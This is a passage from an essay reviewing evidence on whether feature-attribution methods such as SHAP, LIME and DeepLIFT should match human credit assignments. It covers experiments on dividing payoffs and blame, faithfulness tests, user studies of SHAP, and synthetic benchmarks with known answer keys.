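Researchers asked workers on Mechanical Turk to divide 60 gold pieces among three characters playing a video game. One experiment had 75 participants and the other 74, after the researchers removed people who answered too quickly or gave nonsensical answers. In one game, player A could earn 40 alone, B and C could earn 10 each, and any pair could earn 60. The Shapley values are 30, 15 and 15, but 14 people gave answers close to 40, 10 and 10, the amounts the players could earn alone. In each game of that experiment, at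 least 25 people chose equal shares. When the players differed in what they could earn in pairs rather than alone, people divided the gold more equally, although the Shapley values were the same.

The other experiment included games in which solo earnings were a misleading guide to a player's value. In one, A could earn 2 alone and B and C nothing, but A and B were equally valuable once the pairs' earnings were counted. The Shapley values were 25 for A, 25 for B and 10 for C. Most answers lay between equal shares and giving everything to A. Participants gave B about as little as C, apparently because they took A's tiny solo earnings as a sign that A was the strongest player.

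This habit of starting from what each person could do alone makes it more likely that the most common answer to the profit story came from proportional sharing.

The experiments also give reason to doubt that people follow consistency, the property that singles out SHAP's answer in the profit problem. D'Eon and Larson compared games that differed only in that everyone's solo earnings were higher by the same amount, which leaves the Shapley value unchanged. Participants kept the same division in only 58% of comparisons, and most of those came from people who always divided the gold equally. Players who added nothing to any group still got something in 89% of divisions.

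From these two results, d'Eon and Larson conclude that people do not obey consistency, which they call strong monotonicity. People mostly obeyed a weaker condition, that a player who never contributes less than another should not get less. It held in 89% of divisions in one experiment and 96% in the other. People therefore largely agree about who should get more, but not about how much more.

Mechanical Turk workers have a reason to answer quickly, and splitting equally is an easy answer, so the experiments may overstate how much people prefer equal shares. The video game may also have encouraged equal splits, since one participant commented that players of such games usually split their loot evenly, whatever each contributed. But carelessness can't easily explain why the unequal answers followed such regular patterns.

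### Responsibility need not sum to a total

Money comes out of a fixed pot, so giving one person more means giving somebody else less. Responsibility doesn't have to work that way. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define the degree of responsibility of a cause for an outcome as

1 / (N + 1)

where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause. If no such changes exist, the degree of responsibility is 0.

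In the disease-risk tree from 2018, removing either fever or cough lowers the risk from 80 to 0. N is therefore 0 for both symptoms, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the two degrees add up to 2.

If instead either symptom alone were enough to put the risk at 80, removing the fever would make no difference unless the cough had gone too, so N would be 1 and each symptom's degree of responsibility would be ½. With a healthy patient as the baseline, SHAP gives each symptom 40 in both trees. The degree of responsibility distinguishes a tree in which both symptoms are necessary from one in which neither is, but its values don't add up to a fixed total. Chockler and Halpern use elections to make the same point. If somebody wins by 11 votes to 0, each voter's responsibility is 1/6, because five others would have to switch before any one vote mattered. If the result is 6 to 5, each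 of the six winning voters has a responsibility of 1.

In the profit story, though, this measure gives the same answer as SHAP if we apply it to each dollar separately. The top two men each have a responsibility of ½ for each of the first four dollars, and the best man has a responsibility of 1 for the fifth, which adds up to 3 and 2. This calculation follows from the definition and is not a result from the paper. An answer of $3 and $2 could therefore come from thinking about who was needed, without any averaging over orders. The match depends on the men being substitutes for each other. If the lowest score set the profit and all three men had scored 4, each would be fully responsible for all $4, and the total would be 12.

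Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2010), in *Spreading the blame*, tested this measure with a game in which 69 people each joined a team with three computer players. Everyone had 12 seconds to count the triangles in a diagram. The researchers used a different rule for each of three groups of participants:

- **Sum:** the team won if its members' errors added up to 6 or less.
- **Worst member:** the team won if nobody was off by more than 2.
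- **Best member:** the team won if at least one person got the exact number.

After each of ten rounds, participants saw everybody's error and rated each player's responsibility for the result, including their own, from 0 to 10. The ratings did not have to sum to a fixed total.

Gerstenberg and Lagnado compared the ratings with three models. Suppose a team loses under the worst-member rule with errors of 4, 1, 2 and 3. A model based on each player's performance gives them 4, 1, 2 and 3. A model that holds a player responsible only if correcting that player's answer alone would have changed the result gives everybody 0, because two players were over the limit. The third model, the degree of responsibility, gives those two players 5 each and the others 0 on the same scale.

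The degree of responsibility fitted best, with a median correlation of 0.61 between its predictions and a participant's ratings, compared with 0.46 for the model that changes one answer and 0.42 for the model based on performance. People's ratings also depended on the rule that combined individual answers into the team's result.

That gives some support to the idea that people can reason about a function, but it doesn't show that they give one answer. A correlation of 0.61 leaves much of the variation unexplained, and the performance model best fit 17 of the 69 participants. Ratings also changed gradually with the size of the error, even where the degree of responsibility predicted a sharp step between players who crossed the limit and players who didn't.

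Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013), in *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals*, later proposed that people consider both pivotality and criticality. Pivotality is whether somebody made a difference to the outcome, or how close they came to doing so. Criticality is how important the person seemed for the outcome before anybody acted. They report that this model explains the earlier results and a new experiment. Under this model, two people who know the same function and the same inputs could still disagree because they weigh pivotality and criticality differently.

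Relationships between contributors matter too. Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2012) found in *Finding fault* that people blame somebody more when a teammate did well and that success was also needed than when the teammate who did well could have filled in for them. Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2013) point out in *Attributing Responsibility* that people sometimes hold an individual responsible even when that individual's contribution made no relevant difference to the outcome.

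### Cause, blame, intention and order

Participants in the 2017 study had to "assign credit", which could mean several things. What caused an outcome, who is to blame for it and who deserves a reward are different questions. Chockler and Halpern describe a firing squad of ten marksmen. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. The marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death, and the other nine have 0. Degree of blame depends on what each marksman knew, so it is 1/10 for all ten.

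Formal accounts of blame differ on whether the shares must add up to a fixed total. *Responsibility and Blame* has no such requirement, but *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019) starts with the blame that belongs to a whole group and uses the Shapley value to divide it among the members. Whether the Shapley value is suitable depends partly on whether there is a total to divide.

Intentions and roles also affect people's judgements, although Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave intentions out of their definitions. In one experiment in *Allocating moral responsibility to multiple agents* (2020), participants held a company that made decisions about a faulty oil rig more responsible than the company that installed it. People also blamed decision-makers for a bad outcome but did not praise them for a good outcome of the same action. They did not show this asymmetry when judging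 those who carried out the decision. No attribution method could reproduce this pattern using only the function.

Expectations also affect how people assign responsibility. In *Blame the Skilled* (Gerstenberg, Ejova and Lagnado), people judged darts teams, and their ratings depended on the players' skill as well as their performance. *Lucky or clever?* (Gerstenberg, Ullman and colleagues, 2018) proposes that responsibility depends on both an action's causal role and what the action reveals about the person. An input such as a fever has no skill or character, so some of what drives people's judgments about other people has no counterpart in most models.

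The order of events can matter in the real world, too. If Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's gets there first, only Suzy's throw is a cause of the bottle breaking in Chockler and Halpern's more detailed model. The Shapley value averages over every order, so it would not reflect whose rock arrived first unless the payoff function did. Most models take in all their features at once, with no such order. But people reading a decision tree read the features in order, which may have influenced some answers in the 2018 study by Lundberg and colleagues.

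### Sharing money and explaining a score

SHAP's developers treated both the profit story and the sickness score as tests of how people explain a model. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of research on how people explain things, gives some support for this. It holds that people are likely to think an event explains an outcome better if they consider it more responsible for that outcome. But people can choose the best explanation without giving every contributor a share, and dividing money among people raises questions of fairness that dividing a score among symptoms does not.

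Two of the problems can be roughly compared because they have nearly the same structure. In each, two contributors have a joint effect and the third adds nothing. The third is headache in the AND tree from 2019, and recipient 3 in de Clippel and Rozen's first game in the table above. The human consensus gave headache nothing, or very close to it. In both versions of the game with objects, the most common answer was equal shares, which gives recipient 3 $20 of the $60.

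The studies used different participants and instructions, so they don't prove that the story caused the difference. The most likely explanation is that people were reluctant to give somebody no money, whereas leaving out a headache is unfair to nobody. This can't fully explain the answers about money, because the most common answer to the profit story was close to SHAP's, which gives nothing to the man who scored 0. Participants may have felt that he had less of a claim to the money because he had tried and failed at the task that set the profit.

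Researchers could test whether the story attached to a function changes people's answers by giving everyone the same function and telling some that it concerns colleagues sharing a bonus, some that it concerns symptoms, and the rest that it is a model with unnamed inputs. If the answers differed, only the last group's would be a reasonable standard for an attribution method. The function should also include contributors that can lower the total when added to others. Adding a player never lowers the total in any game used by de Clippel and Rozen or by d'Eon and Larson, whereas a cough lowers the sickness score of a patient who already has a fever. Their experiments therefore cannot check the only question on which the comparison between people and LIME that SHAP's developers published in 2017 depended on whether the answer was positive or negative.

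## Whether a good explanation must match what people say

Lundberg and Lee's comparison favours SHAP only if a good explanation should resemble what someone who understands the model would say. They state this as an assumption and don't argue for it. Written out as an argument, it has four steps:

1. The participants understand the model.
2. Because they understand it, the way they divide the credit shows what a correct explanation is.
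3. A method that comes closer to their division is therefore better.
4. A method that is better on a model people understand is also better on models nobody understands.

The participants probably understood the models, though nobody seems to have checked, and they didn't all divide the credit in the same way. Even if all 30 people who saw the sickness score had understood it perfectly and had given fever and cough 1 each, the rest of the argument would still need defending.

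### The case for using people as the standard

People have expectations about the numbers in an explanation. Someone who sees "fever: −3" next to a sickness score of 2 will probably read the −3 as the fever's share of the 2, although under LIME with a narrow kernel it describes the effect of adding a fever to a cough. If most readers treat attributions as shares of a total, a method that calculates shares will mislead fewer of them. This is a good reason to find out what people mean by credit, and asking them to assign it is a direct way to do so.

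A small, transparent model is also the best place to ask this question. The sickness rule has only four cases, and anyone can check them all. If everyone who has checked them thinks a method's answer is wrong, no hidden part of the model could show that the method was right. In a large text classifier, nobody can say with confidence what the correct attribution is for one word.

Human intuition may even be necessary. In *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) prove that an explanation computed from the model alone can help people predict the model's output. Once people have seen the output, though, the explanation can't help them judge whether it is right unless they know something about the subject. The paper's example is an alien who knows no human language and has to sort texts by topic. If an explanation highlights "basketball", the alien can learn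 that the model links this string of characters to sport, but can't tell whether it should.

The theorem shows that people need to know something about the subject to catch a model's mistakes, but not that the explanation should agree with what they know. For example, when an explanation shows that a classifier of religious posts relies on the word "Posting", a developer can recognize the mistake only because the explanation conflicts with what she knows about the subject.

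### What people add when the rule is already known

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because "if they understood the model, interpretation would be unnecessary". On their view, asking people what they think of an explanation measures only its plausibility.

The 2017 study has a reasonable defense against Jacovi and Goldberg's argument. They write about language-processing systems, which nobody fully understands, while the study's rule about two symptoms can be stated in one sentence. The participants also gave their own numbers instead of rating explanations, so an attractive chart or a confident tone could not have persuaded them.

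But if the rule fits in a sentence, researchers can work out everything the model does without asking anybody. The four scores that make up the sickness rule don't determine how to divide the joint effect of the two symptoms or which patient to use for comparison, so the participants' answers can't be correct or incorrect about the model. They show which division people find natural when asked for one, which is useful to anyone who designs explanations.

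Some answers are still mistakes about the model under almost any reading of "credit", such as giving credit to congestion, which never affects the score. Comparing a method with people's answers can reveal that it makes the same mistake, but checking it against the rule works just as well.

Jacovi and Goldberg list several ways to test faithfulness without human judgement. One treats a method as unfaithful if it explains two models differalthough they make the same decisions. On the small models in this debate, the Saabas method fails this test because swapping the order of questions in the disease-risk tree changes its explanation. DeepLIFT's Rescale rule fails on the two networks that compute the same sickness score. SHAP passes in both cases, which is a better argument for SHAP over Saabas than the 2018 user study. The argument's weakness is that it assumes two models with the same outputs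 must share the same reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg report that researchers make this assumption, but don't defend it themselves.

Another of their tests applies when an explanation can make predictions of its own, as an additive one can. A faithful explanation should then predict what the model predicts. For the sickness score, this test gives no clear winner:

| Patient | Model | SHAP's explanation (base 0, then 1 and 1) | LIME's with equal weights (base 2, then 1 and 1) |
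|---|---|---|---|
| No symptoms | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Fever only | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Cough only | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Both | 2 | 2 | 4 |

SHAP's explanation is exact for two patients and off by 4 for the others, while LIME's is off by 2 for all of them. The squared errors add up to 32 for SHAP and 16 for LIME. Which explanation is more faithful depends on whether the patient being explained matters more than the other three, so a test that leaves people out still requires a choice. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open problem, because the available measures rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions.

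In a follow-up, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg go further and call the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue. People explain things to learn, to check or correct somebody's understanding, to assign blame, and to justify or persuade. They argue that plausibility is part of the explainer's motives, not a quality of the explanation. This criticism applies only weakly to SHAP, because Lundberg and Lee derived it from axioms and did not adjust it to fit the participants' answers. It would apply fully to a method trained or selected to produce output that people like.

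### When a correct explanation should surprise people

Many models reach good answers in ways no person would. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, trained a model to choose between four answers to a question about a passage. It got 65.7% right. When they deleted the questions and left only the passages and possible answers, the model kept its original choice in 64.0% of cases, usually with little loss of confidence.

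A person asked to explain one of these answers would start with the question. If the model barely used the question, a faithful attribution would give it a low score, and people comparing the attribution with their own reasoning would rate the attribution poorly. Ju and colleagues conclude that disagreement with people does not count against an attribution, and that researchers should not score methods against human explanations. *ExSum* (2022) likewise says that correct explanations of a model that relies on a spurious cue should align poorly with people's. It notes that researchers have often instead treated a match with human expectations as a sign that an explanation is correct, for instance when "hate" contributes heavily to a negative rating.

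The experiment makes it very likely that the model reached many answers in a way that would look absurd to a reader, but it doesn't quite prove that the model ignored the questions. A quarter of its choices would have stayed the same even if it had picked again at random. An input can also contribute without being needed, as when either of two symptoms is enough to put a patient at high risk.

The best defense of the 2017 study is that its participants had seen the rule. Someone who knows that a classifier relies on "Posting" will give credit to "Posting", even if that rule is silly. A surprising rule is a problem only when the judges know the subject but not the model, as is usual when people mark the important words in a text. The shortcut objection is therefore strong against scoring attributions with such markings, but much weaker against Lundberg and Lee's design.

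Knowing a rule doesn't make people forget what they know about the subject, though, and that is a problem for the study's design. The participants knew that fevers and coughs are signs of illness, so common sense would lead them to give both symptoms positive credit for a sickness score. Dividing the 2 points between the symptoms also gives both positive credit, and LIME's negative values conflict with both approaches. The answers to the sickness question therefore can't show whether people reasoned from the rule or from experience. A rule in which a fever lowers the sickness score from 5 to 2 would separate the two. Participants who reasoned from the rule would give the fever −3, and those who relied on experience would be reluctant to.

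### What people want an explanation for

Kumar and colleagues ask whether Shapley values serve three purposes of explanation taken from legal scholarship: showing respect for the person a decision affects, guiding people on how to get a different result, and giving a basis for judging whether the model is acceptable. They find that Shapley values suit none of these purposes well.

People who ask why something happened to them usually want to know why it happened instead of something else, and they expect a selected cause, not a full list. In an example Kumar and colleagues borrow, a beetle grows unusually long wings at certain temperatures if it has either of two mutations. People are said to prefer the temperature to either mutation as an explanation for the long wings, because the temperature is necessary and neither mutation is. Kumar and colleagues see this preference as fundamentally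 at odds with splitting the outcome among all three factors.

That objection may be too strong. Compared with a beetle that has neither mutation and lives at a normal temperature, a beetle with both mutations gets a Shapley value of 2/3 for the temperature and 1/6 for each mutation, so anyone who picks the largest value will name the temperature. The objection is stronger for a beetle with only one of the mutations. The Shapley value then splits the credit equally between that mutation and the temperature, whereas people are supposed to prefer the temperature in this case too, since another beetle could have grown long wings without this mutation. People's choice depends on other cases they have in mind, which an attribution for a single prediction leaves out.

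For guidance on action, Kumar and colleagues use a model with one feature:

f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)²

The values of x in the population average 0 and have a variance of 1, so the average output is 0. A person with x = 1 gets an output of 2, and SHAP credits the whole 2 to x. Someone who wanted a higher output might see the positive credit and try to raise x. But 2 is the highest output the model can give, so any change in x would lower the output. SHAP's positive credit for the cough in the sickness problem could mislead someone in the same way.

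Attribution methods can fairly be defended on the grounds that an attribution was never meant to be advice. Sarpong and Commey treat attribution as the narrow problem of decomposing one prediction into contributions, and they classify counterfactuals, rules and examples as other kinds of explanation. This defence doesn't help the argument from human agreement, because it implies that the participants were doing one narrow task and that doing it well is different from explaining the model. The best explanation of the sickness score is surely the rule itself.

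On judging whether a model is acceptable, Kumar and colleagues cite fieldwork by Passi and Jackson (2018) in a company's data science team. Managers decided that a model was useful because some of its most important features matched their business intuitions. When other features did not, a data scientist told them that models use "a lot of complex math" and can reveal things people don't know. Disagreement with intuition did not count against the model, so the comparison could not test whether the model was acceptable.

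Kaur and colleagues (2020), as summarised by Kumar and colleagues, observed and surveyed data scientists who used interpretability tools, including the SHAP software. Many misunderstood what SHAP's output represents but still relied on it to decide whether a model was ready for use. This suggests that SHAP's output is not self-explanatory, even to people with training, although it matched what untrained people wrote down for two symptoms.

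### From a rule in one sentence to a model nobody can read

The participants in the user studies started with the rule and produced the credits. People who use explanations start with the credits and try to learn about a model they can't read. Success at the first task is weak evidence of success at the second. For example, someone who knew only SHAP's base value and credits for the sickness score would badly misjudge the score for a fever alone. The participants could not have made that mistake, because they had the rule in front of them.

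Researchers can test whether attributions help people understand a model by showing people the attributions and asking them to predict the model's output, a task known as forward simulation. *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019) cites a 2014 experiment by Štrumbelj and Kononenko in which explanations based on Shapley values significantly improved people's predictions. This is better evidence that Shapley values are useful than any match with people's explanations of the sickness score.

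There are also theoretical reasons for doubt with larger models. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that, for moderately rich classes of model such as neural networks, any attribution method that is complete and linear can do no better than random guessing at inferring how the model behaves. Completeness is another word for local accuracy, and linearity means that the attributions for a sum of two models are the sums of their attributions. SHAP has both properties. The result covers common uses such as describing the model's behaviour near an input, finding spurious features and advising people on how to change a result.

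The theorem shows that these methods can fail this badly, not that they usually do. But it undermines the inference from small models to large ones, because it applies to SHAP whatever people say about fevers and coughs. People's answers seem to favour local accuracy, since the credits they give add up to the total, and linearity leads to the $3 and $2 in the profit story. Properties that seem natural when people divide a total therefore also limit what the numbers can reveal about a complicated model. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question exactly and then running the model repeatedly to answer it, which can work better than many attribution methods.

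*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that even exact Shapley values can give credit to a feature that is irrelevant to a prediction, or give none to a relevant one. A feature counts as irrelevant here if it is in no minimal set of feature values that guarantees the prediction. Suppose a model outputs 1 for any patient with a fever or a cough and 0 for everyone else, and half the population has each symptom, independently. For a patient with a fever and no cough, the fever alone guarantees the output, so the missing cough is irrelevant. SHAP still gives the missing cough −0.125, and gives the fever 0.375.

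According to the paper, such values are likely to mislead decision makers. The −0.125 makes some sense, since the missing cough lowers the probability of an output of 1 when the fever isn't yet known. But a person explaining this patient's result would hardly mention the missing cough. With a healthy patient as the reference, the cough would get 0, so a user study with that reference could not have revealed this problem.

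Jacovi and Goldberg suggest measuring degrees of faithfulness for particular tasks, models and regions of the input, instead of declaring a method faithful or unfaithful. On this view, agreement on the sickness score is evidence about similar models, which have a few yes-or-no features, an obvious reference and no important dependence between features. Few of the models people want explained have these properties.

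### What a match or a mismatch can show

An explanation doesn't have to agree with people to be correct. A method that reported how the score would change without each symptom could be right and still disagree with the participants, because it would measure something different. Agreement isn't sufficient either. A program that split the sickness score equally between fever and cough would match people's answer, but nobody would trust it to explain a large model.

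It is more reasonable to use agreement with people as a sanity check. Software developers run new code on inputs for which they already know the right output, and they learn much more from a failure than from a success. For an attribution method, the check is informative when the judges have seen the model, nearly all of them agree, and they were asked the question the method is supposed to answer. The headache example in the four trees from 2019 probably comes closest to meeting these conditions. None of the trees used headache, so a method that gave it substantial credit would need to be justified.

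LIME's negative values on the sickness score are a less clear failure, because LIME isn't designed to divide up the output.

Even Ju and colleagues, who oppose using human explanations as the standard for judging attributions, see some value in the comparison. Most attribution methods don't use human explanations, so when their results resemble one, the resemblance presumably comes from the model. This argument is sensible for large models, where thousands of attributions are possible and a match is unlikely to be an accident. It is weaker for two interchangeable symptoms, where a match could more easily happen by chance.

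### Whether fitting intuition makes explanations useful

If explanations are for people, perhaps they should be judged by whether people do better with them. Early results for SHAP were mixed. In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) showed 796 Mechanical Turk workers explanations of two models that predicted the price of Airbnb listings and asked which model would be more accurate. Workers chose correctly 61.6% of the time with SHAP and 54.8% of the time with random numbers presented as an explanation. The difference was larger in the version of the data with more features (69.5% against 60.2%) than in the other version (52.6% against 49.5%).

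Weerts and colleagues studied a task closer to real work, in which users decide whether an alert, a case flagged by a model, is correct. They ran two experiments with 159 participants in total, mostly students. In one, 102 undergraduates judged ten cases of people whom a model had classified as earning over $50,000 a year. They first saw only the features and the model's confidence score, then judged each case again with SHAP values added. Accuracy was 0.59 without SHAP and 0.61 with it, not a significant difference. In a further test, the researchers found that any difference was smaller than 0.05, which they had set as the smallest difference that would matter. Participants did not find the task easier with SHAP either.

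The students' written reflections show that they tested predictions by comparing SHAP's explanations with their own intuition. They took intuitive SHAP values as evidence that the prediction was correct, and otherwise adjusted the confidence score in their heads. One group thought that a probability was too low because SHAP showed that a capital gain had reduced it, when they expected a gain to raise it. Testing predictions this way didn't make the students noticeably more accurate.

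The other experiment measured how well SHAP's values matched people's intuitions and tested whether SHAP helped more when they matched. First, 20 students looked at cases from a dataset on Portuguese school pupils and said whether each feature, such as absences or earlier failures, made a pupil more or less likely to belong to the class that the model was predicting. The researchers compared these answers with SHAP's values. Then 57 people judged whether the model's alerts were correct, with SHAP values for half the cases and without them for the rest.

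Weerts and colleagues found no significant effect of showing SHAP, of agreement with intuition, or of the combination. The estimate for the combination is so imprecise that it is compatible with a large benefit or a serious harm, so the experiment doesn't show whether matching intuition helps. People also tended to be less accurate on cases where SHAP matched intuition, but this was not significant under the strict threshold the researchers had set to account for running many tests. It also concerns which cases were hard, not how seeing SHAP affected people.

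This experiment also only partly tests Lundberg and Lee's assumption. The 20 students had never seen the model, a random forest with 13 features, so their answers reflected what they believed about pupils. Weerts and colleagues therefore measured how well SHAP matched knowledge of the subject, whereas the 2017 study measured how well it matched knowledge of a rule.

SHAP changed what people paid attention to. In one case, 2 of 20 people who saw no explanation mentioned the pupil's absences, compared with 11 of 29 who saw a large SHAP value for absences. An explanation can therefore influence people's reasoning without improving their decisions.

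Chen and colleagues isolated the influence of intuition by making up the explanations. Their 242 participants used a person's age and education to predict whether that person earned more than $50,000. They also saw a model's prediction and a note of which feature mattered more. Most people think that education matters more than age. Among the 70 participants who believed this and also believed that income rises with both, 90.71% of answers agreed with the model's prediction when the explanation highlighted education, compared with 83.57% when it highlighted age for the same predictions.

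So a fitting explanation made people more willing to accept the same prediction. Whether that is useful depends on whether the model tends to be right when its explanation looks sensible. If it does, and the explanation is faithful, people can treat an odd-looking explanation as a warning. A method that produced sensible-looking explanations for every prediction would remove this warning. Another group saw the two features only as "A" and "B", which gave them little basis for judging the predictions. As the alien example would suggest, they agreed with the model more often, 70.64% of the time compared with 54.32% for everyone who saw the real names.

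The most recent of these studies, a 2026 trial by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, compared eight versions of the Shapley value. Thirty-seven people, including five professional fraud analysts, made 3,735 decisions about whether cases from five datasets were risky. Some cases came with no explanation. For the rest, the screen looked the same and only the version of the Shapley value changed. After each decision, participants rated their confidence and said whether the explanation was clear or confusing.

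No version made people significantly more accurate. Accuracy depended far more on how wrong the model's score was. Three versions clearly raised confidence, though the abstract describes the increase as consistent across explanations. The table gives results for four of the eight versions. For accuracy and confidence, a figure above 1 means higher odds than with no explanation, and for clarity it means higher odds than average. The insertion score, a standard measure of faithfulness, tracks how quickly the model's certainty returns as features are restored to an empty input in order of importance.

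| Version | What replaces absent features | Insertion score | Accuracy | Clarity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint-marginal | Values drawn separately for each feature | 0.75 | 1.19 | 1.52 | 1.20 |
| Marginal | Values drawn together from the data | 0.75 | 0.76 | 1.18 | 1.11 |
| Conditional | Values from similar cases | 0.77 | 0.99 | 1.23 | 1.58 |
| Filtered conditional | Values from cases with a chosen range of outputs | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 1.30 |

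Participants found the filtered version confusing, although it had the best insertion score of all eight and concentrated its credit on the fewest features, a property many researchers expect people to like. Across the study, none of the standard measures was associated with greater clarity or confidence, and explanations that concentrated credit on few features were associated with lower confidence.

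Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. More confidence without more accuracy is worrying, but it doesn't prove that people followed the model's mistakes more often. The study is also limited as a comparison of Shapley values, because the screen showed only the four features with the largest values. Two versions could differ a lot further down the list and still look alike to participants. Nobody asked the participants how they would have divided the credit themselves, so their ratings of clarity are the closest thing to a measure of fit with intuition. Even the version they found clearest did not reliably improve their decisions compared with no explanation.

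## Where a correct attribution could come from

Lundberg and Lee turned to people because a trained model doesn't come with a set of correct attributions. Researchers can check a classifier's predictions against labels, but no dataset records that a fever should get 3 points of credit for a prediction and a cough 2. To define correct attributions, researchers would first have to choose a reference population, since SHAP's credits for the sickness score change sign depending on that population. They would also need a rule for dividing joint effects, and they would have to decide whether the attributions should describe the model or the data.

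Suppose an infection causes an illness, and in the training data every infected person has a fever and nobody else does. A model given both features can predict the illness perfectly from the fever alone. For an infected patient, an answer key for that model gives all the credit to the fever, while one for the illness itself gives it all to the infection. SHAP under the conditional convention splits the credit equally, because each feature perfectly predicts the other.

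Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, distinguish these two kinds of ground truth and choose the one that describes the model, even if the model relies on an accidental pattern. That is the right choice for testing SHAP, LIME and DeepLIFT, which are supposed to explain models, but it doesn't settle which reference to use or how to treat joint effects. Sarpong and Commey think that asking which of two conflicting explanations is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. Researchers have built several substitutes for an answer key, and each one builds in some of these choices.

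### Networks with weights set by hand

The surest way to know what a model does is to choose its weights. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) did this for small neural networks, so that each network shows one kind of behaviour, such as adding features or cancelling one feature with another. To get the correct attributions, they set features to a reference value, usually 0, and recorded how the output changed.

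This works well for a weighted sum but is harder when features interact. In one network, a yes-or-no feature determines the weight of a continuous feature. Lee and colleagues compare it to a credit score in which how much salary matters depends on whether the client is young or old. Say that salary is 10 and its weight is 1 for young clients and 3 for old ones. An old client then scores 30, and the reference, a young client with no salary, scores 0.

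The published key removes the salary first, while the client is still old, and the score falls by 30. Making the client young then changes nothing, because there is no salary left to weight. Reversing the order gives a very different key:

| | Salary | Age group |
|---|---|---|
| Published key | 30 | 0 |
| Key with the order reversed | 10 | 20 |
| SHAP | 20 | 10 |

These figures follow from the published formulas, so even exact Shapley values fail the test. In the benchmark, Shapley value sampling (a way of estimating SHAP values) had a mean squared error of 0.073 on this network, while DeepLIFT had 0.000. If the order were reversed, a method that gave 30 and 0 would do worse than SHAP.

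For the network with cancelling features, Lee and colleagues use the opposite order, so they credit the continuous feature with its full effect and assign the loss of that effect to the feature that cancels it. For AND and OR networks, they divide the change equally, as SHAP would, and use either an all-true or an all-false reference depending on the output. Each choice is defensible, but a method's average score over these networks mixes several definitions of credit.

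Setting a network's weights by hand gives the clearest answer when the correct credit is zero. One such network has features that add the same amount to every class's score, so they can't affect the predicted probabilities. The version of DeepLIFT in Captum, a popular library, gave these features enormous credit, an error that a survey of users would probably have missed. Lee and colleagues traced it to a normalisation step that Captum applied at the wrong layer, and the error disappeared when they corrected that step.

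The benchmark also shows that SHAP can score badly because of how Shapley values are estimated, not how they are defined. Kernel SHAP and Shapley value sampling estimate the same quantity, but on the network with cancelling features, Kernel SHAP had an error of 0.470 and Shapley value sampling had an error of 0.055.

### Data made from a known rule

Most models learn their weights, so other researchers control the data instead. In *AGOP-IxG*, Katakam (2026) generated data with 20 features, only five or six of which affect the label. In the simplest task, each of three classes gets a score that is a weighted sum of five features, and the label is the class with the highest score, after some random noise. Katakam trained a network on the labels and calculated the correct attributions from the labelling rule. Each feature's share is its weight for the predicted class times its distance from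 the average, ignoring the sign.

The network is never given the rule, though, and may have learned something else. On the two harder tasks it reached 100% accuracy on its training data despite the random noise in the labels, so it must have memorised some of that noise. If it used the irrelevant features to do this, as it may have, a faithful explanation would credit them and the benchmark would count that as an error. Katakam scores only correctly classified cases, because the network may have used other features to reach a wrong answer, but it could also have used them in the cases it classified correctly.

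The linear key would also credit a feature that has the same weight for all three classes. Such a feature can never change which class wins, so a network trained on the labels does not need it. The benchmark's weights are random, so exact ties are unlikely, but the key still credits whatever part of a weight the classes have in common.

For the harder tasks, the key multiplies each input by the slope of the rule at that point. For example, one class score is x₀x₁ + x₂. If the first two features are 2 and the third is 3, the key is proportional to 4, 4 and 3, because the full product is credited to both of the first two features. SHAP, with averages of 0 as the reference, splits the product between them and gives 2, 2 and 3. The third feature is therefore the least important in the key but the most important in SHAP, so exact SHAP values for a network that had learned the rule perfectly would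 still not get a perfect score.

A simpler kind of key only marks where the relevant features are. In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) pasted circles, squares and triangles onto crowded pictures and used the pixels in each shape as the key. They used the same backgrounds for every class, so the background couldn't reveal the class, and their networks classified about 99% of test images correctly. This key is more convincing than most synthetic ones, but a network could recognise a filled square from its corners, and a method would then score worse for correctly leaving out the middle.

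Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) probably encountered a case of this in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*. They raised the level of a noisy signal for a stretch of time, and the attributions seemed to concentrate on the moments when the level changed. A model can reasonably use those moments and ignore the rest of the raised stretch.

### Keys measured on the trained model

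Miró-Nicolau and colleagues measure the correct attribution on the model itself, so they don't need to know what the model learned. Their images are silhouettes of cartoon birds built from parts such as wings and a tail. They delete one part and record how much the model's output falls, which gives that part's importance. In the framework they build on, the training images include birds with missing parts, so a bird without wings is not an unusual input. The model doesn't have to be accurate, because the measured attribution describes whatever the model does, including its mistakes.

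But the answer key still depends on which change is made. If either the wings or the tail were enough for the model to identify a bird, deleting just one would not change the output, so each would get an attribution of 0.

The researchers' test on tabular data makes a much smaller change. Each of three features runs from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, and the key is the effect of lowering a feature by one step. The label is "yes" if a weighted sum of the features, each put through a sine curve, is above 0.6. Suppose all three features are 0.9. The sum is about 0.86, so lowering a feature by one step doesn't change the label, and the key for every feature would be close to 0 if the model had learned the rule well. SHAP with a reference of all zeros would describe the same model just as correctly, but it would give the most heavily weighted feature two thirds of the credit and the others a sixth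 each.

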